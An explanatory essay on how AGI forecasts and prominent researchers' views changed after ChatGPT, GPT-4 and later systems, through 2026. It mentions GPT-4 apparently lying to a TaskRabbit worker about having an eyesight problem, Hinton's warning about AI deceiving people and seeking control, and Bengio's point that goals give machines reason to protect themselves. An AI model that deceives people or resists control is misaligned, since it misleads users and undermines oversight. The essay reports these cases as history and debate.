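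Gato, which DeepMind announced in May, was a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster said they had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and video games in one system. After Gato did so, they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. That was a sensible response to the question, but it depended a lot on the question's peculiar list of tests.

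Even people watching the predicted date of AGI move closer underestimated how far it would move. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give that July. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the crowd expected May 2035, but the best forecasters went on to give June 2030.

ChatGPT had a much smaller immediate effect. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) followed a median forecast that had been recorded since April. Nine days after the launch, it concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the median at all, it was "not by much". The median had been somewhere in 2028 at the end of October, so it had moved two to fourteen months earlier, perhaps partly before the launch.

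GPT-4 seems to have mattered more than ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and ten days later Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported that Metaculus predicted weakly general AI in a little over two years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, also from 2023, gives a slightly later median of January 2026.

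Counting in years exaggerates the difference between the two seasons, because a forecast date that is already close cannot move 13 years closer. In the spring of 2022 the forecast wait shrank by about two-thirds, from 20 years to six and a half. Between the end of October and late March it shrank by more than half, from five or six years to a little over two. Proportionally, the winter of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed opinion almost as much as the spring of PaLM and Gato. But most of that change came after New Savanna's reading on 9 December, so either forecasters were slow to react to ChatGPT, or GPT-4 caused most of the change. GPT-4 was already trained when ChatGPT launched, so it too was existing progress that outsiders had not yet seen.

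These medians are noisy. The median on the harder question moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, though no obvious event that summer made AGI seem seven years further off. By the following March it was about 2033. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post fitted a straight line to these forecasts and calculated when the predicted date would equal the current date. The result was October 2025, or 31 October 2023 if the line began in 2022, and both dates have passed.

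In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more deliberate exercise, a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a good record on shorter-term questions, worked in teams and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. They gave their last forecasts on 31 October, a month before the launch. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions with the institute, reports a median date for "advanced AI" of 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The definition again had four tests, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. On 31 October the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one.

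The tournament's teams had seen the same news as the Metaculus crowd. One team's summary mentions Gato and the fall in the Metaculus median, then describes a split among its members over how much recent progress should count. Some extrapolated from the impressive models of the past year or two, while others pointed out that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years.

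The institute surveyed the participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% and the experts' was 25%. In the tournament, the same people had given 21% and 45.5% for AGI by 2050. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions of AGI rather than from ChatGPT making them more sceptical. The tournament forecasts were about when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, while the survey required AI that was a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

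Both the first round and the follow-up survey asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the first round and 3% in the follow-up. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten experts answered the first time, compared with 58 in the follow-up. These results show no sign of a large effect from ChatGPT, but the follow-up could easily have missed a small one, because it offered no reward for accuracy and some people may have answered before ChatGPT came out.

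### The race after the launch

Companies reacted much more quickly. In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. In January Microsoft, which had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, announced a further investment that news reports put at $10 billion. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

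Most of the first products of this race used models developed before it began. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had announced in 2021. Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. At first, then, the race changed what companies were willing to release more than what they could build. The public saw several years of work within a few months, which must have looked like a sudden acceleration.

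Money took longer to have an effect. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about the same in 2023, when Amazon was cutting back on warehouses. The total rose to well over $200 billion in 2024, largely because of AI data centres, and has kept rising. Customers now contribute a lot too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

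Some of this spending would have come anyway. AI companies had been making their models larger for years, OpenAI was already raising money when it released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors too. But investors seem unlikely to have paid for data centres on this scale without a product that people were visibly using. The launch probably brought some spending forward, though there is no good way to work out how much.

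### What the measurements show

If the race sped up research, benchmarks should show it. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems, and it stops being useful once the best systems solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each system by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This allows two systems to be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other systems' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

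In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. That date is almost a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch estimated it by fitting two straight lines to the scores and finding where the slope changes most, so it could easily be some months out, and the method would give a single date even if progress had sped up gradually. A 15-point gain does not correspond to any fixed amount of useful work, and companies have strong reasons to train their systems for the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain.

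METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt them. For each system, it fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the system itself takes. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give longer estimates of the recent doubling time, 4 months and 4.5 months, but these are still much shorter than 196 days.

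METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest systems well, and it considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. A deeper problem is that its tasks need checkable answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for tidy work and leaves out most of what makes real jobs hard. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI, in which the tasks AI can finish are much shorter. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle in OpenAI's work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

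His evidence weakens any argument that AI will soon do a person's job because its time horizon is long enough. It is less relevant to whether progress sped up in 2024, since the tidy tasks were tidy before then too. Two measures built in different ways show a faster trend from about the same time, so a real acceleration is likely, at least on the kinds of problem that benchmarks cover.

The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. ChatGPT may have contributed indirectly, because reasoning models need a lot of computing both to train and to run, and companies in the race that followed its launch had been paying for computing. A delay of a year or more between a rush of investment and better systems is also about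 what one would expect. The timing is therefore consistent with the race, the new methods or both as the cause, but not with the idea that ChatGPT's launch itself marked a jump in ability.

### How forecasts moved after 2023

While measured progress was speeding up, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was moving later. In March 2023 the forecast was about mid-2025, and by late October 2025 it was 17 October 2027, according to Anthony's question page. A 2026 reading from Metaculus was slightly earlier, at 3 September 2027. By then the median for the harder question had moved much earlier, to 8 November 2030, after staying at about 2032 or 2033 in readings over the previous three years.

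The forecasters of March 2023 were evidently too optimistic about weakly general AI, the easier question, which had not resolved by the date they predicted. I suspect the list of tests is part of the reason, since no company gains much by proving that its best system can learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours. The median forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In 2026 forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would put it in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Fewer people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from different questions need not add up exactly, but AI should not surpass people at everything before it can match them.

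In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. By January 2026, the group expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said that many others had also moved their forecasts later over the previous year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were.

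In April, the group moved its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo changed his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The group cited new METR results and the performance of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which led Kokotajlo to cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one.

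That cut shows how much judgement goes into these forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster, and the forecast date depends enormously on the answer. So in August the group began to favour another method, which estimates how much AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extends that trend. The new method brought their dates only slightly closer.

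The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland, quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Unlike any of the evidence from 2022, METR's estimate was of how fast one company was improving its systems, and it suggested that Good's loop, in which machines help to build better machines, had weakly begun. Zvi gives the 2027 date less than even odds, and complains that people who changed their minds because of the report should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months.

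Most experts are much further from this view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

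Those years are easy to misquote because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for a 20% chance that it doesn't, the year by which the experts give even odds of AGI must be later than 2050. If AGI does arrive this century, they see a 25% chance that it comes after 2065, so the even-odds year is probably between 2050 and 2065.

The panel's most useful result avoids the problem of defining AGI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked members to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the panel's makeup cannot explain the rise. It was modest, and about three-quarters of participants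 stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

Recent results suggest that forecasts should have moved further. Todd compared forecasts from 2025 with what had happened by October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. He had underestimated it too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. But he agrees with most forecasters that there have been no large effects on employment or economic growth so far, as we would expect if Naam is right about the difference between benchmarks and work.

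*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the general move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power all show it independently. But these sources are not fully independent. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited both Metaculus and AI Impacts in their arguments, and Metaculus forecasters read the same blogs as everyone else. Agreement among several sources is still better evidence than a single source, but some of this agreement comes from the sources influencing each other.

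### How much can be credited to the launch?

Forecasters on Metaculus had largely brought forward their estimates of when AGI would arrive before ChatGPT launched. The common claim that the launch sharply brought forward such estimates, as in Antena 3's account, may still well be right for AI researchers in general. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022, before the launch, their estimate had hardly changed since 2016, even though PaLM and Gato were already out and the Metaculus median had already fallen sharply. Published research had apparently not been enough to change their estimate, but something in the next fourteen months brought it forward.

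An anonymous commenter under Leong's 2023 post suggests why. Anyone who had used GPT-3 could have seen what was coming, but most people had only read about it, and the news about AI had "the same breathless tone and hype" as the news about cryptocurrency scams. People had to try a system to tell whether it worked or was another disappointment like IBM's Watson, which had also been famous. Researchers had better access than the public, but many worked on other kinds of AI and had no particular reason to try a language model before everyone else did.

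If that is right, a different release could have had the same effect. GPT-4 came only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so without ChatGPT researchers would probably have had a similar shock in the spring of 2023, and the survey that October might have had similar results. The stronger case for a lasting effect on the pace of AI is therefore commercial, because the launch gave Microsoft a reason to attack Google's main business and gave Google a reason to stop holding its chatbots back.

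## Which prominent researchers changed their minds, and why?

Surveys and forecasting sites mostly record predicted dates rather than the reasons for them, but in 2023 a few famous researchers publicly explained why they had changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had developed some of the main methods behind language models, and Douglas Hofstadter had written a book that drew many people into AI. All three had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but by the summer of 2023 they said that it might be close and that this frightened them.

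Someone can believe AI is advancing quickly without believing it is dangerous, but news reports often conflated the two views. These researchers seem to have changed their minds about speed first. Bengio and Hofstadter both say they had not worried earlier because such machines seemed remote. Other people who knew the technology just as well saw the same chatbots and kept their views, either because they did not think fluent writing was evidence of much or because they did not think a more intelligent machine would be more dangerous.

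### Hinton's two reasons

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. In March 2023 he told his employer, Google, that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and *The New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. He told the newspaper he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so, the German broadcaster DW reports. He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but "I think they soon may be", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*.

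Hinton changed his mind partly because of PaLM, Google's large language model. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that he was struck when it could explain why a joke was funny. He had long used this as his own test of whether a machine understood anything, because getting a joke requires knowing a lot about what people expect.

His other reason was that copies of a digital system can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the same network and gives each copy different texts to read. The training program works out which changes to the parameters would improve each copy's predictions, averages these changes, and applies the result to every copy, so each one benefits from what all the others have read. People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same connections. A physicist has to explain what she knows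 in sentences, and her students take years to absorb it. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one of them has learned.

Engineers had trained networks in parallel for years, so Hinton already knew about the technique, but he changed his mind about how machines compare with brains. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, MIT Sloan reports, and now he suspected that they might be a better form of intelligence. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told *MIT Technology Review*, as Fortune (2023) reported.

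ChatGPT played a smaller part in Hinton's change of mind than the headlines suggested. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, nearly eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and in a later interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Hinton credits the chatbots that Google made before OpenAI's. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* mentions both PaLM and ChatGPT. But PaLM's ability to explain jokes cannot have been enough by itself if his views switched suddenly in 2023. Yann LeCun, an old friend who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in June that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier. The race that followed ChatGPT's launch also troubled Hinton, who told *The New York Times* that it might be impossible to stop.

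Both of his reasons concern AI's ability, and Hinton gave separate arguments for why a very able machine might do harm. He said that malicious people could use it and that nobody would be able to stop it if it wanted control, so "we have to stop them wanting control", as he told a Toronto event that Information Age covered. He also expected AI to create an underclass of people who would never have a job. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who shared the stage with him, called his warning about extinction an interesting thought experiment. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, has not softened his views. In a later conversation on StarTalk, which The Singju Post transcribed, he discussed AI's capacity to deceive people and its potential to surpass human reasoning.

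### Bengio's change came in two stages

Bengio, who founded the AI institute Mila in Montreal, has given the clearest account of how he changed his mind. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from their own. He understood the argument, but it hardly changed his work. Human-level AI still seemed "decades to centuries away", he writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023).

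When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. By his own account, he became impressed over the next month or two, as he realised that the system had more or less mastered language. Time describes his reaction as "visceral", which makes it sound quicker than it was. He still thought ChatGPT lacked what psychologists call System 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning that people use for a difficult sum. GPT-4 was then clearly better at this too, probably without any new principle in its design.

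Bengio had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might supply the missing kind of reasoning. He therefore had two reasons to expect human-level AI sooner. Existing methods were going further than he had thought they could, and researchers might be close to finding what those methods lacked. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, a narrow range given that he had just realized his previous estimate might have been wrong by a century. The range ended in 2043, four years before the date to which AI researchers gave even odds that autumn, although he and they were not forecasting exactly the same thing.

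He also adopted Hinton's argument about sharing and added that human speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. At that rate, reading out GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take more than 2,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody needs every parameter to learn something useful from a model, but the difference is still large.

His views on danger changed more slowly, over the winter and spring. He realised that anyone could adapt a harmless model for a malicious purpose at almost no cost. Programmers had built AutoGPT, which turned a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to control such an agent. In June, he told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because it would take so long to prepare.

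Bengio suspects that he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that your life's work might be harmful. This explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence about AI, and he admits that biases probably still affect his thinking. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) argues that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm could be so large. He does not claim that catastrophe is likely, and says he would really like someone to convince him not to worry. In a TED talk, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) repeated the warning and described what he called a safer path. Later that year he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI without goals of its own.

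### Hofstadter and the end of a theory

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from matter that has none. In June 2022 he was still unimpressed by language models. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" in these replies. Critics answered that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense if the user first told it that some questions might be nonsense. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI used the same kind of question, about Columbus arriving in 2015, to show the improvement.

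A year later, Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview with Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he says he used to think it would take hundreds of years for a computer to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he was torn between five years, twenty years and having no idea. He thought about it nearly every day and found it terrifying.

ChatGPT was the latest in a long series of shocks for Douglas Hofstadter, who also mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, the programs that beat the best Go players, and machine translation. But he had a particular reason to find language models upsetting, because his theory explained the self as a loop in which a mind perceives and represents itself, while signals in these models travel only from input to output. He had never imagined that deep thinking could come from such a network. He slightly overstated the problem for his theory, since a model's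 output is fed back in as input before it produces each new word, which is a sort of loop, though a much simpler one than he had in mind.

Hofstadter changed his mind mostly about speed. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he was depressed by the prospect of humans becoming insignificant beside something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. His fear of AI was not new. In 2014 he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, according to his former student Melanie Mitchell, who was there. He feared then that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be easy to imitate with a bag of tricks.

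He was frightened by how fast AI systems were improving, but he still did not trust the existing ones. In the same interview he mentioned ChatGPT's false proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, though the number is 4 when n is 1. Shortly afterwards he warned that it was a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world, The Decoder (2023) reports.

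### A convert without a conversion

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, changed his mind gradually. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the possible dangers of GPT-2, and he went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but Carlini (2025) writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he was right for the wrong reasons. GPT-2 was too incompetent to hurt anyone, he writes, and the people worried about its successors had the better argument.

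As evidence, Carlini cites the improvement since then and a hundredfold fall in the price of using models over three years. He infers that AI that is less than brilliant can still be dangerous if it is cheap and follows instructions. A fraudster now has to research a victim for hours to write a convincing personal email, which limits the number of victims. A language model could do that research for thousands of people in minutes, without the scruples that might stop a person from robbing the elderly. Carlini applies the same reasoning to governments that want to watch their citizens and to employers who would accept slightly worse work for a much lower wage bill. He gives at least a 10% chance that American unemployment will exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervenes.

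Carlini puts human extinction on the same spectrum as these harms, but considers it less likely and expects it later, if at all. Preventing the nearer harms would then be good practice for preventing extinction. He acknowledges that this fails if AI goes from useful to superhuman within days or weeks, because there would be no time to practise. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, so his worries did not stop him from working on AI.

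### Why fluent writing did not persuade everyone

Before ChatGPT existed, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had explained why a fluent chatbot would not impress her. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages usually follow which, until it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

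In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues applied a similar argument to large language models. They argued that such a model combines words according to how often they occur together in its training data, and the reader supplies the meaning. On this view, better prose is not evidence of understanding, because producing prose is what the training rewards. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

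Hofstadter gave a good reply in his interview with Kim, saying that symbols acquire meaning when they consistently track things in the world, whatever the system using them is made of, and that chatbots' words increasingly do this. Bengio gave a more practical reply when he told The Hub that the models could solve puzzles that were not in their training data. Asked whether the models had any real thought, he said he did not know whether the interviewer had any.

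Much of this disagreement is about the word "understanding", and it matters less for danger than it first seems. A program that can break into a bank's computers is a threat whether or not it knows what a bank is. The octopus story also includes a prediction that now looks wrong, that a system trained only on text will fail in unfamiliar situations. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though Bender could fairly answer that, unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about both.

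Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told The Hub that babies learn how the world works by interfering with it, and that much of what they learn is never written down on Wikipedia or anywhere else. She also thought that journalists exaggerated what the systems did. One widely repeated story was that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for keeping bots out, and had lied about being a robot. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not reach the web, and that a person had suggested TaskRabbit and typed everything in.

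Her correction is important, but part of the story still holds. According to OpenAI's own report, the model came up with the excuse that it had a problem with its eyesight. Three years later, Fortune (2026) published a book excerpt that still presents the episode as evidence that GPT-4 could model a person's mind. The excerpt also cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-3 passed 40% of classic tests of this ability and GPT-4 passed 95%. The psychologist Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that trivial changes to such tests could make GPT-3.5 fail, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the classic versions.

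Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the World Science Festival that he "certainly wasn't blown away" by ChatGPT. He had always expected more data to help systems better approximate how people use words, but had never thought this would be enough for AGI. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Aaronson recalls an email debate from before the launch in which Marcus and Hofstadter were both more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. A year later, only Hofstadter had changed his mind. Yet Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, because he thought that unreliable systems in wide use were also dangerous.

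LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that machines would eventually surpass people, but he thought language models lacked essential components, such as the ability to plan. He told The Hub that ChatGPT surprised the public because it appeared suddenly as a product, while researchers had been surprised two or three years earlier. In talks that year he offered a simple calculation. If each word has a 1% chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of staying on course (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and a 500-word answer has less than a 1% chance.

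The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models can notice a mistake and go back, and companies have since trained them to do so.

LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio mainly about the danger of AI. He argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, and that orangutans, which are clever but solitary, have no such desire. He said engineers would build AI without that desire and gradually make it safe, as they had done with jet engines. Bengio replied with Bostrom's point that almost any goal would give a machine reason to protect itself, even if it had no desire to dominate, and added that nobody knows how to specify a goal precisely. LeCun answered that if people could not build AI safely, they would not build it. This is the weakest part of his case, because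 it relies on every company being willing to stop, and Google and Microsoft had just spent the winter rushing out chatbots for fear of each other.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defended the proposition that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The audience voted before and after the debate.

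LeCun's view of the technology was closer to Bengio's than to that of Mitchell, his debating partner. According to von Wendt's (2023) summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, although important parts were missing, while Mitchell did not. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell would not give a number, and argued among other things that such talk distracted people from real harms. Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% was a range for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers. He explained this in a comment under the summary, after the figure had circulated as his estimate of existential risk.

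Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the proposition, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for the opponents because the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes.

The win was unreliable. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. Even with 500 randomly chosen replies, chance could shift the result by about four points. An early count had shown support at 61%. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio's side, still thought LeCun and Mitchell had come across well, perhaps because LeCun sounded moderate beside Mitchell. The safest conclusion is that few people changed their minds, although nearly everyone had said they were open to doing so.

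### How the predictions have fared

LeCun still does not think language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In June 2023 he predicted that autoregressive language models, which write word by word, would disappear within five years. He has until 2028, but the leading chatbots of 2026 still work this way. He was closer to the truth in saying that they needed to learn to reason, since training on more text was not enough and companies had to add a stage of reinforcement learning to build reasoning models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to work on the alternative he prefers, systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

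Marcus can claim some of the same credit, and he remains a critic. His complaint that the systems make random mistakes and cannot be trusted also still has force. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* (October 2023), he mentioned the lack of trustworthy driverless cars, an example that has dated faster. According to Carlini, Waymo's driverless taxis went from 10,000 trips a week in November 2023 to 150,000 a year later. It is also hard to regard a system that solves nearly all of FrontierMath as merely an approximation of how people use words.

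Mitchell was right about the TaskRabbit story, but the limitation behind it has largely gone. AI systems can now use the web, run programs and complete software tasks that would take a person many hours, without anyone typing in each step. Her deeper point, about whether they want anything, remains unsettled. Her belief that society is resilient enough to absorb the shocks has not yet faced a severe test. Bender is no less critical than before. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the term "artificial intelligence" is mostly marketing.

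The worried researchers made fewer predictions that anyone can check yet. Tegmark told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one, and those people were wrong. The earliest date in Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years is 2028. Carlini's five-year prediction runs until March 2030, and so far there has been no large effect on employment. Hinton's claim that chatbots would soon surpass people has come true in some kinds of mathematics and programming but not in most work. The arguments about whether machines that surpass people would escape human control are harder to check, because Hinton and Bengio were warning about systems more capable than any that existed in 2023, and good behaviour by weaker systems would not prove them wrong.

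## How did human extinction enter public debate?

At the beginning of 2023, human extinction from AI was discussed mostly by the small group of people who had read Nick Bostrom. By November, 28 countries had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm from AI. Hinton and Bengio helped make the danger credible, but an open letter, a magazine article, a Senate hearing and a one-sentence statement forced politicians to answer questions about it.

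Most governments then turned to other issues until 2026, when AI companies themselves began to talk about slowing down. The word "extinction" does not appear in several of the best-known documents, which often refer to catastrophe or loss of control instead. Some express at least as much concern about jobs.

### A pause, or a shutdown

The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 letter on research priorities, acted first. On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted labs and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days later, explained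 that the institute did not want anyone to withdraw ChatGPT or stop other AI research.

Fortune (2023) reported that the open letter drew more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The total eventually reached 31,810.

The letter does not mention extinction. It comes closest with the question of whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Other questions in the letter are about propaganda and whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". People with worries as different as Bengio's and Marcus's could therefore sign it.

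The institute also cited OpenAI's own words against it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, OpenAI had promised to act as if the risks of AGI were existential, and had said that the most advanced developers might "at some point" need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to build new models. In its letter, the institute quoted this passage and argued that this point had already come.

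No leading lab announced a pause. Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so a six-month pause might not have delayed the company's work much. The institute had not explained how anyone would check that a lab had stopped, or why six months would be enough.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an article that TIME published the same day, he predicted that everyone on Earth would die if companies built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. The article, which did not discuss jobs, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would track every specialised chip sold and put a falling limit on the computing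 power anyone could use for training. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

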